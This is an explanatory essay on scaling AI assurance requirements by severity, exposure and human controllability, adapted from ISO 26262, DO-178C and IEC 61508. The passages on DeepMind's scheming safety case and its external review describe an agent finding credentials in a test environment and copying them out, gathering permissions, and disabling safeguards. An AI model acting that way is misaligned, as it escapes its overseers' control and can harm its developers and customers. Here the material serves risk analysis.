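# Tiering assurance requirements for AI deployments by severity, exposure and human controllability

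## How safety standards match evidence to criticality

Assurance is justified confidence, based on evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. Engineers who build cars, aircraft and industrial plants sort systems, or functions within a system, into a few levels according to what a failure could do, and the level determines how much testing, review and documentation is required. Developers and regulators of artificial intelligence (AI) now have to decide how much evidence to require before an AI system is used for a given task. They also have to decide whether to require less evidence when a person supervises the system and can step in if it goes wrong.

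The car industry answers yes to the second question. Under its functional safety standard, ISO 26262, a manufacturer may do less to prove a function safe if an ordinary driver could probably prevent an accident when the function fails. AI systems can act faster than a person can follow and do more than a person can check. Whether the same approach suits them depends on what the standard's levels are and how engineers assign them.

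### Basic terms

A hazard is a potential source of harm. In ISO 26262, harm means physical injury or damage to people's health, so damage to the vehicle alone does not count. Risk combines the probability of harm with its severity. *On the Application of ISO 26262 in Control Design for Automated Vehicles* (Schildbach, 2018) sets out these definitions and explains that, because nobody can eliminate all risk, engineers try to eliminate unreasonable risk, meaning risk that society would judge unacceptable in the context.

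Functional safety is the part of safety that depends on electronic and software systems working correctly or failing safely. An airbag that fires on a smooth road is a functional safety problem. ISO 26262 covers only malfunctions, meaning departures from what the designers intended. A camera that works as designed but misses an obstacle in poor light falls instead under a companion standard, ISO 21448. This distinction matters for AI because many errors of learned systems look more like the camera's missed obstacle than the airbag's misfire.

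Criticality is how much depends on a system not failing, judged before anyone decides how much evidence to demand. Developers often present the evidence in a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a given use. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (Barrett, Fox and colleagues, 2025) gives an example whose top claim is that deploying an AI system poses no unacceptable cyber risk. Smaller claims support the top claim, and test results or other evidence support the smaller claims.

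A model is the trained program that turns an input, such as a question or an image, into an output. A deployed system is the model together with its tools, permissions, safeguards, users and setting. An agent is an AI system that carries out a task through a series of its own actions, such as running code or sending messages. The same language model might suggest recipes on a food website or, as an agent with access to a hospital's prescribing software, change patients' doses. The second use is far more critical, so a level must apply to a deployed system in a particular use rather than to the model alone. Car engineers likewise rate a malfunction in a driving situation rather than a component by itself.

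### Integrity levels in industrial plant

An integrity level ranks a safety function or requirement by how rigorous its development and evidence must be. The idea spread through IEC 61508, a general standard for electronic safety systems that the International Electrotechnical Commission first published between 1998 and 2000. For example, a valve might shut off the feed to a chemical reactor when pressure climbs too high. Engineers estimate the risk without the valve and compare it with the risk they will tolerate. The gap between the two determines the valve's safety integrity level (SIL), from 1 to 4.

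Each level is ten times stricter than the one below it. For a function that has to act once a year or less, SIL 1 allows a probability of dangerous failure between 1 in 100 and 1 in 10 each time the function is needed, and SIL 4 allows between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in 10,000. For functions in frequent or continuous use, the standard sets the range in dangerous failures per hour, which is 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ at SIL 1 and 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ at SIL 4.

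Those numbers make sense for hardware, because valves and circuits fail at random, at rates that engineers can measure and add up. Schildbach explains why software is different. Its errors are systematic, meaning that a wrong specification or a coding bug produces the same failure whenever the same conditions recur. A second copy written by a separate team offers poor protection, because independent teams tend to make the same mistakes. Engineers also can't test software as exhaustively as hardware. They therefore rely mostly on how a team develops the software.

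Werling, Faller and colleagues (2025) reach a similar position in *Safety Integrity Framework for Automated Driving*, which describes, from inside the company, the safety work behind BMW's first "eyes-off" driving system. The system operates in motorway traffic jams at up to 60 km/h. They write that because there is no broadly accepted statistical way to validate software reliability, the industry relies on processes and methods tried in past projects and collected in standards. The admissible failure rate determines the integrity level, which in turn determines the methods used.

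An integrity level sets a target for hardware that engineers can calculate against, but for software it prescribes an amount of care. This rests on the contested assumption that more care yields fewer dangerous failures.

### What changes from one level to the next

ISO 26262, first published in 2011 and revised in 2018, adapts IEC 61508 to road vehicles. Its levels are called Automotive Safety Integrity Levels (ASILs) and run from A (lowest) to D (highest). A rating of QM, for "quality management", ranks below A and means that a manufacturer's ordinary engineering practice is enough.

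Schildbach reports a hardware target of 10 random failures per billion hours for ASIL D and 100 for ASIL B and C. For software, the methods change with the level. The standard highly recommends semi-formal modelling languages, which describe a design in diagrams with fixed meanings, for ASIL C and D, while informal descriptions are enough for B. At A, a team may talk through a design in a walkthrough, while higher levels call for a formal inspection. An exceptional route for components with a long record in the field requires an observed incident rate below 1,000 per billion hours for ASIL A, 100 for B, 10 for C and 1 for D.

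The gradation is clearest in aviation. Aviation authorities use DO-178C to approve the software in commercial aircraft. *A Practical Implementation of Customized Scrum-Based Agile Framework in Aerospace Software Development* (Umer, 2025) lists the standard's five levels, with the number of objectives and the test coverage required at each. An objective is a result the developer has to demonstrate, for instance that the code meets its requirements. Some objectives also require independence, meaning that someone other than the person who wrote an item must check it.

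| Level | Worst effect of a failure | Objectives | Of these, with independence | Structural test coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Catastrophic: multiple deaths, loss of the aircraft | 71 | 30 | Modified condition/decision |
| B | Hazardous: serious or fatal injuries to a few people | 69 | 18 | Decision |
| C | Major: much heavier crew workload, discomfort or minor injury | 62 | 5 | Statement |
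| D | Minor: slight loss of capability or comfort | 26 | 2 | None |
| E | No effect on safety | 0 | 0 | None |

The last column refers to structural coverage, which measures how much of the program the tests have exercised. Suppose a line of code deploys reverse thrust only if the aircraft's weight is on its wheels *and* the pilot has pulled a lever. Statement coverage requires the tests to run every instruction at least once, and a single test with both conditions true achieves that. Decision coverage requires the combined condition to come out both true and false, which takes two tests. A tester could satisfy it by changing only the wheels condition and never find out whether the lever does anything. Modified condition/decision coverage requires the tests to show that each condition can change the outcome on its own, which takes three tests: one with both conditions true, one with only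 the wheels condition false, and one with only the lever condition false. The extra testing is trivial in this example but becomes expensive in a flight control computer with many thousands of such decisions.

Levels A and B have nearly the same number of objectives, 71 and 69. They differ mainly in who does the checking and how thoroughly. Level B requires 18 independent checks, compared with 30 at Level A, and its coverage requirement is less strict. The large drop in the number of objectives comes between Levels C and D.

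The required rigour also extends to tools, because a bug in a program that measures test coverage could hide a bug in the aircraft. *Towards Modified Condition/Decision Coverage of Rust* (2024) examines whether the programming language Rust could be used in Level A software. It notes that the coverage tools would also have to qualify, and to a stricter standard for Levels A and B than for lower levels. Much of the Rust compiler would have to meet that standard, because its developers are building the coverage functions into it.

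*Design Dimensions for Software Certification* (2019) gives passenger entertainment as an example of Level E, the lowest level. The developer of such a system has no DO-178C verification objectives to meet but, as Umer points out, must still justify the classification to the authority. Without this requirement, a developer could avoid any higher level by declaring a system harmless.

DO-178C sets the level by the severity of the worst failure. The description of severity includes the effect on crew workload, but the standard does not separately score how often the dangerous situation arises or how likely the pilots are to recover. Car engineers score severity, how often the situation arises, and the chance of recovering from it.

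### The ISO 26262 table

The procedure in ISO 26262 is called hazard analysis and risk assessment. A team first describes the function, such as electric steering, and lists the ways it could malfunction. It then combines each malfunction with driving situations to define hazardous events, such as the steering pulling hard to the left on a motorway beside a lorry. The team gives each hazardous event three ratings.

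Severity (S) is how bad the harm would be if nobody averted it, from S1 (light and moderate injuries) through S2 (severe injuries that people will probably survive) to S3 (injuries they may well not survive). Exposure (E) is how often or how long the vehicle is in a situation where the malfunction could cause that harm, from E1 (very low probability) to E4 (high probability). Controllability (C) is how likely the people involved are to avoid the harm by reacting correctly in time, from C1 (simply controllable) to C3 (difficult or impossible to control). A higher number is worse on all three scales. Each scale also has a zero class, and an event rated zero on any of them is classed as QM.

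*The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features* (Abbaspour, Mahadevan and colleagues, 2026) reproduces the table that turns the severity, exposure and controllability ratings into a level.

| Severity | Exposure | C1 | C2 | C3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| S1 | E1 | QM | QM | QM |
| S1 | E2 | QM | QM | QM |
| S1 | E3 | QM | QM | A |
| S1 | E4 | QM | A | B |
| S2 | E1 | QM | QM | QM |
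| S2 | E2 | QM | QM | A |
| S2 | E3 | QM | A | B |
| S2 | E4 | A | B | C |
| S3 | E1 | QM | QM | A |
| S3 | E2 | QM | A | B |
| S3 | E3 | A | B | C |
| S3 | E4 | B | C | D |

Each cell in the table follows from the sum of the severity, exposure and controllability class numbers. A sum of 10 gives ASIL D, 9 gives C, 8 gives B, 7 gives A, and anything less gives QM. Of the 36 combinations, one gives D, three give C, six give B, eight give A, and the remaining 18 give QM.

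Why should adding work, when risk is a matter of multiplying probabilities? Werling and colleagues write the underlying calculation out for situations that come and go quickly:

rate of injury = rate of the situation × probability that the system fails in it × probability that a collision follows × probability that the collision injures someone

Exposure corresponds to the first factor, controllability to the third and severity to the fourth. If each step up a scale represents a roughly constant multiple, adding the class numbers amounts to multiplying the factors, as with logarithms. The second factor, the probability of failure, has no rating of its own, and the level is meant to reduce it.

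Adding the scores also means that one step on any scale counts the same as one step on any other. A potentially fatal event that drivers can easily control (S3, E4, C1) sums to 8, as does an event that causes at most moderate injury but that hardly anyone could avert (S1, E4, C3). Both are ASIL B, and an assessor using the table cannot give the possible death more weight than the lesser injury.

### Two worked cases

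Werling and colleagues work through a lane-keeping hazard with simplified figures. A car is driving itself behind another vehicle in a traffic jam. The vehicle in front steers around a third one that has stopped partly in the lane. If the automated car stays in the middle of the lane, it hits the stopped vehicle. Suppose this situation comes up once every 50 hours of operation, a collision always follows if the system does nothing, and one such collision in ten is fatal. A system that never reacted would cause 0.02 × 1 × 0.1 = 0.002 deaths per hour, which is intolerable. If the limit for this hazard is one death per billion hours, the system may fail to react at most once in two million encounters.

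To determine the ASIL, the team has to set that number aside and use the classes. The harm may be fatal (S3), the situation is fairly uncommon (E2), and no one can be relied upon to prevent the crash (C3). The classes add up to 8, so the requirement to avoid the partly blocking vehicle is ASIL B. ASIL B determines which development methods the programmers must follow, while the failure budget shows the designers that testing alone will never be enough, since supporting the figure would take about two million trials without a failure. The proposed design has three separate sensing channels, based on camera, radar and lidar (a laser scanner), and the car brakes when any two of them agree.

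ISO 26262 sometimes lets engineers split a requirement between redundant parts and develop each part to a lower level, but each part must be able to meet the requirement by itself. No single sensor can do that here, so all three channels stay at ASIL B.

The second case shows how much the controllability rating can vary. *SAFARI* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) collects 3,000 hazard assessments from industrial car projects, all concerning a vehicle that produces drive force when it should not. In one, the car is slowing from 40 km/h at an urban junction while a pedestrian, cyclist or other vulnerable road user crosses 33 metres ahead. The experts rated severity S3 and exposure E4, the worst class on each scale, but rated controllability C1 because the car was already slowing and the distance gave the driver a realistic chance to avoid the person. These ratings add up to 8, which corresponds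 to ASIL B. A language model gave the same scene the same severity and exposure ratings but rated controllability C3, which raises the sum to 10 and the requirement to ASIL D.

In this example, the difference between B and D depends entirely on a judgement about the driver. A reduction in required assurance granted because a person is expected to intervene is called a controllability credit. Here it lowers the requirement by two levels. This raises the permitted rate of random hardware failures from 10 to 100 per billion hours, and for a component that relies on its field record, it raises the threshold from 1 to 100. Looking up the level is mechanical, but the ratings used in the lookup require judgement. Wu and colleagues report that two safety engineers, after a round of calibration, independently reviewed each of the 3,000 cases and agreed on about 90 per cent of the annotations. A senior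 colleague settled the rest. That is good agreement for expert judgement, but the engineers still differed over something in a fair number of cases.

The credit for controllability can also take a function out of the scheme. Abbaspour and colleagues analyse a driver-assistance feature that lets people take their hands off the wheel on motorways. They rate the event in which it wrongly switches on while the car is on an unsuitable road beside a motorway as S2, E2 and C2, which sums to 6 and gives QM. They record no safety requirement because the driver is responsible for using the feature in the right place. With C3 the event would have reached ASIL A. They object that engineers then treat QM as certifying that the function is harmless, although the driver may not know which roads are suitable and the error can arise in a learned perception system in which nothing has malfunctioned. They conclude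 that any AI perception component needs a further analysis under ISO 21448, whatever its ASIL. The argument is persuasive and follows from the definition of functional safety, since a low ASIL describes only the risk from malfunctions and a perception error of this kind need not involve one.

### The case for proportionality

The most obvious reason standards use levels, instead of demanding the best available evidence for everything, is that effort is limited. *Development and Validation of Functional Model of a Cruise Control System* (2016) reports that some hazards of a cruise control were rated ASIL C, mostly because cars spend so much time on the roads in question. It warns that needlessly high ratings make safety tests more expensive, the system more complex and development slower. The warning is fair, but the paper also suggests taking account of how seldom the malfunction would occur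 at high speed, which needs care. Engineers assign the level to make the malfunction rare, so they cannot then cite that rarity as a reason for a lower level.

Higher confidence also takes more work to establish. Barrett and colleagues examined a seven-component fragment of a safety case for an AI system, in which every component had to hold. To be 95 per cent confident in the overall claim, they needed about 99.3 per cent confidence in each component. By the same arithmetic, 99 per cent overall would require nearly 99.9 per cent in each, which allows about a fifth as much doubt per component. Complete safety cases have many more components. No developer could establish such high confidence for every use of every model, and for most uses no one would benefit.

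A uniform rule is therefore too strict for low-risk systems or too lax for high-risk ones. If it is strict enough for the hospital agent that changes doses, the recipe website must pay for independent reviewers and exhaustive tests to prevent a bad meal. Most such projects would be abandoned, or their owners would learn to treat the paperwork as a formality. A rule suited to the recipe website would let the hospital agent go into service on evidence that nobody would accept for a car's steering.

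Good tiering can even change the design. Werling and colleagues describe an ordinary lane-keeping assistant, the kind that expects the driver to keep watching the road. A violent pull on the steering would overpower a driver with both hands on the wheel, so it calls for an ASIL D safeguard. A gentle drift out of the lane is something the driver can usually correct, and it usually ends up at QM. The engineers can meet both requirements by fitting a simple limiter that caps the steering force. The limiter, which needs no complex perception, gets the full ASIL D treatment, and the complicated lane-detection software does not. The company spends its most expensive evidence on a part small enough to check properly. (The sum rule sets a condition on this: with controllability at C1, the drift reaches QM only if severity and exposure together come to 5 or less.)

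Matching evidence to criticality saves work mainly on less critical systems. Barrett and colleagues observe that a system that presents less risk needs less confidence and so less work, but that for the most critical systems it may be clear from the outset that maximum effort is necessary.

This scheme is still incomplete for AI. According to Werling and colleagues, ISO/PAS 8800, the car industry's guidance on AI components, does not yet vary its recommended methods with the integrity level, so a perception model with an ASIL D requirement gets the same list of AI methods as one with an ASIL A requirement. Writing in early 2025, Barrett and colleagues found no counterpart to ISO 26262 or DO-178C for frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models. Without a standard defining how much rigour a given level of risk demands, developers had to decide for themselves how much assurance was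 enough.

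## Severity and exposure, and how they change for AI

A developer who applied the car industry's table to an AI system would need to rate severity and exposure before considering human intervention. Car engineers can base both ratings on accident statistics and records of how people drive. An AI system can cause harm without injuring anyone, or harm thousands of people at once, and its developer often doesn't know what people will use it for.

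### The severity scale

ISO 26262 ties its severity classes to the Abbreviated Injury Scale, which accident researchers use to grade a single injury from 1 (minor) to 6 (maximal). In 2018 the US road-safety agency, NHTSA, assessed a generic lane-centring system, and its report reproduces the standard's suggested cut-offs.

| Class | Injuries | Suggested cut-off |
|---|---|---|
| S0 | None | Less than a 10% chance of any injury |
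| S1 | Light and moderate | More than a 10% chance of an injury graded 1 or higher |
| S2 | Severe, survival probable | More than a 10% chance of an injury graded 3 or higher |
| S3 | Life-threatening with survival uncertain, or fatal | More than a 10% chance of an injury graded 5 or 6 |

An event belongs to the highest class whose cut-off it reaches, so S3 covers everything from an 11 per cent chance of a critical injury to certain death. The standard defines severity as the extent of harm to "one or more individuals", but the class does not depend on how many people are harmed, so a malfunction that could kill forty bus passengers is S3, the same class as one that could kill a lone driver.

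### The exposure scale

An annex to ISO 26262 gives guide values for exposure based on either the share of operating time a situation takes up or how often it arises.

| Class | Probability | Share of operating time | Frequency |
|---|---|---|---|
| E0 | Incredible | – | – |
| E1 | Very low | Not specified | Less than once a year for most drivers |
| E2 | Low | Under 1% | A few times a year for most drivers |
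| E3 | Medium | 1% to 10% | Once a month or more for an average driver |
| E4 | High | Over 10% | On almost every drive |

According to the consultancy Kugler Maag, exposure should be rated by frequency when a fault stays hidden until a certain situation arises, such as an airbag that will not fire in a collision, and by duration when a fault takes effect at once, such as headlights that go out at night. For common situations, engineers can look up the exposure class. *Deriving a representative variant for the functional safety development* (2020) refers to a catalogue of classes that the German car industry association derived from statistical data.

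For the duration case, Werling and colleagues replace the first two factors of their injury formula with the share of driving time spent in the situation and the rate of failures per hour in it. If a car spends a fifth of its driving time following a lorry, and would wrongly accelerate once in every 100 million hours of following, the failure occurs once in 500 million hours of driving. An AI system that answers separate requests fits the frequency column better, because each request is a short event, while an agent that runs a company's servers around the clock fits the duration column.

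Neither column includes the probability of failure, which the level is meant to reduce. A hospital agent that sets doses all day has an exposure of E4 whether it errs once a week or once a century. Exposure and probability of failure are easy to confuse. *Estimating the Brittleness of AI* (2020), which discusses integrity levels for machine learning, explains exposure only as "likelihood". *On Quantification for SOTIF Validation of Automated Driving Systems* (2023) finds a similar confusion in ISO 21448, the companion standard for errors that occur without a malfunction, where a note describes exposure as the probability of encountering "triggering conditions".

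Low sun that blinds a camera is a triggering condition because it helps to cause the error. Exposure should depend on whether anyone would get hurt if the camera missed an obstacle. Werling and colleagues make this distinction when they first rate a hazard, leaving out rain because it makes inadequate braking more likely but, in their analysis, doesn't alter the consequences. For a language model, the equivalent of low sun is an oddly worded request. The rarity of such requests helps to estimate how often the model will fail, but not how often failure would matter.

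The size of the fleet stays out of the rating too. ISO 26262 tells engineers to ignore how many vehicles carry a system, which stops a manufacturer from claiming low exposure for an option that few buyers choose. The US Federal Transit Administration, in a study of driver-assistance systems for city buses, defines exposure as the potential for the vehicle to be in the operating situation. The study also warns about averages. Steep hills may be rare for cars in general, but a bus whose route includes one climbs it on every run. (The analysts used national averages anyway, because they had no particular route in mind.)

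### How splitting situations lowers the level

As NHTSA describes, a hazard takes the worst level found among its hazardous events. An analyst can therefore lower the requirement by dividing driving situations more finely. Suppose a car spends 16 per cent of its time on motorways, where a certain malfunction would be S3 and C3. Exposure is E4, so the requirement is ASIL D. If the analyst divides motorway driving into twenty equal situations by lane, weather and time of day, each takes up 0.8 per cent of operating time, which is E2, and the worst level drops to ASIL B. The permitted rate of random hardware failures rises tenfold, although the car has not changed.

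A more detailed analysis makes it more tempting to understate exposure, because it divides operating time among more situations. NHTSA used four variables (speed, road type, manoeuvre and the presence of pedestrians) to define 48 driving situations. For a single use, smooth acceleration and deceleration, the Federal Transit Administration study lists ten categories, including lighting, weather and whether passengers are standing. Taking one value from each category gives about 31,000 combinations. If each combination were rated separately, the average one would account for 0.003 per cent of the bus's operating time.

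The standard has a rule against dividing situations too finely. According to the Federal Transit Administration study, a situation must be detailed enough to rate but broad enough "to avoid inappropriate lowering of the ASIL". How broad is a matter of judgement. Werling and colleagues' treatment of rain suggests a workable test, which is to divide situations only by details that change the consequences. Their final validation also adds up the risk from all the scenarios and compares the total with a limit, so dividing the scenarios more finely doesn't change the result.

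Splitting is even easier with AI because requests vary so much. A general chatbot might handle 50 million conversations a day, one in 100,000 of which comes from a patient asking whether two medicines are safe together. These conversations are a tiny share of use, and most users will never have one, so either column of the table gives a low class. Yet the service has 500 of them a day, disproportionately from people who take several medicines and ask often. The situation is as routine for them as the hill is for the bus. A fair assessment would group every conversation in which a wrong answer could cause serious injury, whatever its topic, and rate exposure for the people who have those conversations.

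### One death or thousands

The car scale stops at fatal injury to the people in one accident, which is reasonable for cars because few car accidents kill more than a handful of people. For AI systems, it leaves out the important distinction between events that could kill a few people and events that could kill many. If each tenfold increase in deaths added one severity class, an event that could kill a thousand people would be S6. Under the sum rule, S6 with E4 and C3 would total 13, three more than the sum that gives ASIL D.

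The standard scale handles rare situations less well. An event rated S3, E1 and C3 adds up to 7, which is ASIL A. NHTSA stresses that such results are intended, because a severe hazard that rarely has the chance to do harm may present little risk. That reasoning is sound for one crash, but if the event could kill a thousand people, the extended scale would give 10 instead of 7 and require ASIL D.

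In 2025, Google DeepMind published a safety case arguing that its model Gemini 2.5 Pro lacked the ability to cause severe harm by scheming, meaning covertly pursuing goals its developers did not intend. The safety case did not define severe harm, but *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) traces the term to another DeepMind paper, which uses it for "incidents consequential enough to significantly harm humanity" and deliberately leaves the threshold open. That paper excludes any harm that happens regularly, such as a self-driving car crash, so even the worst event on the car industry's severity scale would be too minor to count.

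DeepMind left the threshold open because it believed that society, not a company, should decide which harms are severe. The reviewers replied that until society reaches a consensus, the developer has to state what scale of harm its argument covers, because nobody can review a claim whose main term is undefined. They are right about that. They set their own threshold after consulting New York's RAISE Act, a law on frontier AI, and the risk bands of the UK's National Protective Security Authority (NPSA). California's frontier AI law, SB 53, uses the same figures as the RAISE Act.

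| Source | Term | People harmed | Money |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 and RAISE Act | Catastrophic | More than 50 killed or seriously injured | More than $1 billion in property damage |
| NPSA | Severe | 101 to 1,000 killed, or thousands of casualties | Billions of pounds of economic impact |
| Reviewers of the DeepMind case | Severe | More than 100 killed, or thousands of casualties | More than $1 billion in losses |

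Severity labels are inconsistent across these scales. An incident that killed 60 people would be "catastrophic" under the California and New York laws, yet too small for the British band labelled "severe". The two American laws also count serious injuries together with deaths, so 51 serious injuries and no deaths would be enough. The threshold of 50 is fairly arbitrary, since the version of the RAISE Act that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 set it at 100.

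All of these thresholds apply to a single incident. A model whose bad advice killed one patient in each of 500 hospitals over a year might never cross any of them. SB 53 also covers only harm that comes about in certain ways, such as through help with a weapon of mass destruction, a cyberattack carried out without meaningful human oversight, or a model's escape from its developer's control. A plain mistake by a dosing agent would not qualify even if it killed more than 50 people. The thresholds mark where particular legal duties begin, and a developer who used them as a severity scale would have no class for an AI system that could kill five people or thirty. A workable scale needs several classes between a single death and the legal thresholds, and more above them. The NPSA's bands, which rise in steps, are a better model for this than a single threshold.

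### Harms to rights and harm that cannot be undone

Some of the worst documented failures of automated decisions caused no physical injury. *AI Harmonics* (Vei, Giudici and colleagues, 2025) cites the Dutch welfare case, in which a risk-prediction system wrongly identified thousands of families as having committed childcare benefit fraud. The families lost money and were treated unequally. Because the car scale rates severity by physical injury, it would class these harms as S0, and therefore QM.

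One remedy is to widen the description of each class. The US military's system-safety standard, MIL-STD-882E, already does this. Its top category includes any mishap that causes death, permanent total disability, irreversible and significant environmental damage, or a loss of $10 million or more. *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (Khlaaf, 2023) builds on that standard and applies a category called "critical" to language models. This category covers discriminatory harm that may injure several people physically or mentally, and consequential errors that affect many individuals. The Dutch case would rank high under that wording.

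Whoever defines a severity category has to decide which losses are equivalent. MIL-STD-882E puts a death and a $10 million loss in the same class, and a standard for AI would also have to rank wrongful accusations against these losses. Vei and colleagues try to base the ranking on data. They take annotated reports from a public repository of AI incidents and rank the harms by severity. They use ranks because numerical scores proved unreliable, and report that curators of one incident database often gave the same incident different severity ratings. They also measure how concentrated each type of harm is, using a relative of the Gini coefficient, the usual measure of income inequality. Political and physical harms were the most concentrated.

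The caution about numbers is justified, but it creates a problem for anyone who hopes to keep the car industry's table. The sum rule needs steps of roughly constant size, and a ranking gives only the order of the levels. A rights scale could still be used with a lookup table if people filled in each cell individually. The incident data are also limited because they cover only past events and so omit any catastrophe that has not yet happened.

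In *How to evaluate the risks of Artificial Intelligence*, Novelli, Casolari and colleagues criticise the 2023 draft of the EU's AI Act for sorting systems into risk categories mostly by field of use. They propose rating each system in specific scenarios instead, so that its category could change with the circumstances. Their method comes from climate science, which treats risk as the product of a hazard, the things exposed to it, their vulnerability, and how people respond. Including vulnerability is useful because wrongly losing a month's benefit may only annoy one household but get another evicted, and a severity class based on the sum of money would miss this difference. To decide whether a category fits, Novelli and colleagues weigh the rights at stake against the burden that the safeguards put on other rights. People still have to judge what the weights should be, but making them explicit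 makes them easier to dispute.

Any of these types of harm can be irreversible. For environmental damage, MIL-STD-882E puts significant harm in the top category if it is irreversible and in the next one down if it is reversible. Any severity scale for AI agents should make the same distinction. An agent that deletes a customer database causes a brief disruption if the company can restore last night's backup, but may end the business if it can't. The reviewers of the DeepMind case estimated that the chance of recovery would be moderate if someone quickly noticed that a model had disabled a safeguard, and very low once a model had compromised critical national infrastructure. A developer could reasonably claim a lower severity class for harm it can undo, provided it has tested the recovery procedure and the recovery comes before other people suffer the consequences.

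### Exposure without fixed conditions

Measuring exposure as a share of operating time is useful only if engineers know roughly what situations the system will encounter. For automated driving, they therefore write an operational design domain (ODD), a statement of the conditions in which the system is meant to work. Werling and colleagues' traffic-jam system, for example, will not activate in rain or at roadworks. When the jam clears, it prompts the driver to take over, and if the driver doesn't respond, it stops the car in its lane. Engineers can count from fleet data how often a slower car cuts in under the conditions the ODD specifies.

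Khlaaf objects that general-purpose models have no operational design domain (ODD). They have so many possible applications, each with its own risks, that evaluating their safety in general is intractable. A company that deploys such a model also can't tell when the model has left the conditions in which it behaves as intended, because nobody has specified those conditions. Khlaaf was writing in March 2023 about models such as GPT-3, which mostly produced text. Models that also browse, run code and send messages operate in far more kinds of situations.

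Attackers also make exposure harder to estimate. An exposure class assumes that situations arise independently of the system's weak points. This is reasonable for driving, because drivers don't look for the bend where their steering would fail, but attackers look for requests that defeat an AI system's safeguards. Once someone publishes such a request, it can become common within days even if ordinary users would almost never have typed it, so past frequency doesn't predict future exposure.

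Attackers also make the arithmetic behind the table unreliable. Werling and colleagues caution that multiplying separate factors can give the wrong answer when several of them depend on a common variable. An attacker is such a variable, because the same person creates the dangerous situation and picks the input most likely to make the system fail in it. Khlaaf distinguishes safety, which protects the surroundings from the system, from security, which protects the system from hostile surroundings, but allows that a threat can count as one kind of hazard. If so, hazard analysis can cover attacks, but it can't rate their exposure by how often the situation arises in ordinary use. For a system open to the public, any situation that an attacker would benefit from creating should start at E4, and the developer should have to show that access controls justify a lower rating.

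### Permissions

An agent with no password for a company's live systems is never in a position to bring them down. Its exposure to that hazard rises as soon as an engineer gives it the password, even though the model hasn't changed. The reviewers of the DeepMind case describe several ways this could happen by accident. In one, a researcher runs a test in an environment that is supposed to be sealed but has a privileged account and unrestricted internet access. The agent looks through what it can reach, finds credentials and copies them to an outside server. In another, an engineer lets a coding agent change the configuration of a service that is close to live use. A reviewer approves the change, which then sets off a cascading failure among cloud customers when the load varies normally.

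The reviewers rate both scenarios as moderately plausible without further layers of defence, and say that skill at concealment would help the model but is not necessary. They also note that permissions can add up across copies. If a company runs many instances of a model, each with the limited access its task requires, their combined access may come close to that of an administrator for the whole network. An assessment of any one instance would not reveal this.

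The sealed-environment scenario also breaks the exposure scale's assumption that a fault doesn't change which situations a system encounters. A steering fault doesn't take a car to more dangerous roads, but an agent that has started to go wrong can use its permissions to obtain more of them, and so reach situations that its developer had rated as rare or impossible. An agent's exposure rating should therefore reflect everything it could reach with the access it holds, not only what its task normally involves.

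### Copies that fail together

On 19 July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike sent its customers a faulty configuration update that crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers. An estimate cited in the review of the DeepMind case puts the cost to the British economy alone at up to £2.3 billion. The outage involved neither an attacker nor AI, but it is still the clearest precedent for what could happen when many organisations depend on the same model, because a provider can change a model for all its customers at once.

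Severity and exposure ratings for a single machine would have given no warning, because one crashed office computer injures nobody and rates S0. Leaving fleet size out of the exposure rating makes sense for cars because each car endangers only the people near it and fails independently of the others. If the fleet doubles, the accidents double, but the risk is spread over twice as many people.

Correlation between failures belongs in the severity rating because it makes events larger without changing each copy's exposure or failure rate. Suppose a million copies of a system each have a one-in-a-million chance of failing on a given day. If they fail independently, about one fails each day, and the people around it cope. If a shared flaw makes them all fail together, a million fail at once, on average once every 2,700 years or so. The expected number of failures per day is one in both cases.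 An assessor should list "all copies fail at once" as a single hazardous event with its own, much higher, severity rating.

An AI version of the CrowdStrike outage might not legally count as a catastrophe. The CrowdStrike outage's estimated cost exceeds a billion dollars, but the California and New York thresholds refer to property damage, and much of the cost of an outage is lost business. The reviewers' threshold would include it because it counts losses of any kind.

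### Bounding the deployment

Khlaaf also gives the best reply to the objection about ODDs. Aviation authorities certify a particular aircraft design against particular requirements, rather than vehicles in general. Similarly, an assessor can assess the risks of each intended use of a general-purpose model separately. Khlaaf proposes describing each use by its field of application, the people involved and their roles, how data enter the system and outputs leave it, the protected characteristics of those affected, and the assets at stake. Even if nobody can bound the model itself, a recipe assistant built on it with access only to recipes has quite ordinary exposure.

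In car engineering, Werling and colleagues write, redefining the product so that the dangerous situation becomes rarer or its consequences milder usually reduces risk more than anything else. They add that if the benchmark is how well people do the same job, a narrower domain may raise the standard, because people may also have fewer accidents there. This qualification applies equally to AI.

The reply depends on something enforcing the boundary, as the traffic-jam system does by not switching on in rain. An instruction telling a model to discuss only recipes is a much weaker barrier, since a determined user may get the model to ignore it. Withholding the password to the payment system is a stronger one. The reply also depends on the developer stating the boundary. DeepMind's safety case was for "internal deployment", and the reviewers could not establish whether this meant the laboratory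 or the whole of Google. Exposure would be far greater across Google, which has about 185,000 employees and products that billions of people use.

However, a deployer can limit only its own use. A hospital can restrict what its dosing agent may access, who may instruct it and which drugs it may prescribe, and arrive at defensible ratings for severity and exposure. But it cannot know how many other hospitals run the same model and would receive the same flawed update at the same time. Only the model's provider can rate the risk from such an update, which becomes more severe with each new customer even if no hospital's own ratings change.

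## Controllability as car-safety engineers define and measure it

Controllability is the only one of the three ratings that depends on how people can react once a dangerous event has begun. Severity rates how much harm the event could do, and exposure rates how often it could happen. Car engineers have spent more than thirty years working out how to rate controllability.

### From a British guideline to an international standard

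Engineers needed the controllability rating because severity alone hardly separates one driving hazard from another. Monkhouse (2022), in *Conceptualising Automated Driving Shared Control Hazard Causes*, points out that even a benign fault in a moving car could conceivably end in a death. If engineers looked only at the worst outcome, a distracting dashboard light and a locked steering wheel would both get the top severity class, even though a driver is more likely to cope with the light.

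Monkhouse traces the use of controllability in car safety to DRIVE, a group of European research projects in the early 1990s. The DRIVE engineers sorted faults into five categories, from "nuisance only" to "uncontrollable", and related each category to an integrity level. At about the same time, the British government set up the Motor Industry Software Reliability Association (MISRA), because electronics had taken over most engine functions within a decade and there was no agreed way to make the software safe. MISRA's *Development Guidelines for Vehicle Based Software*, published in November 1994, combined controllability with the severity of the likely accident.

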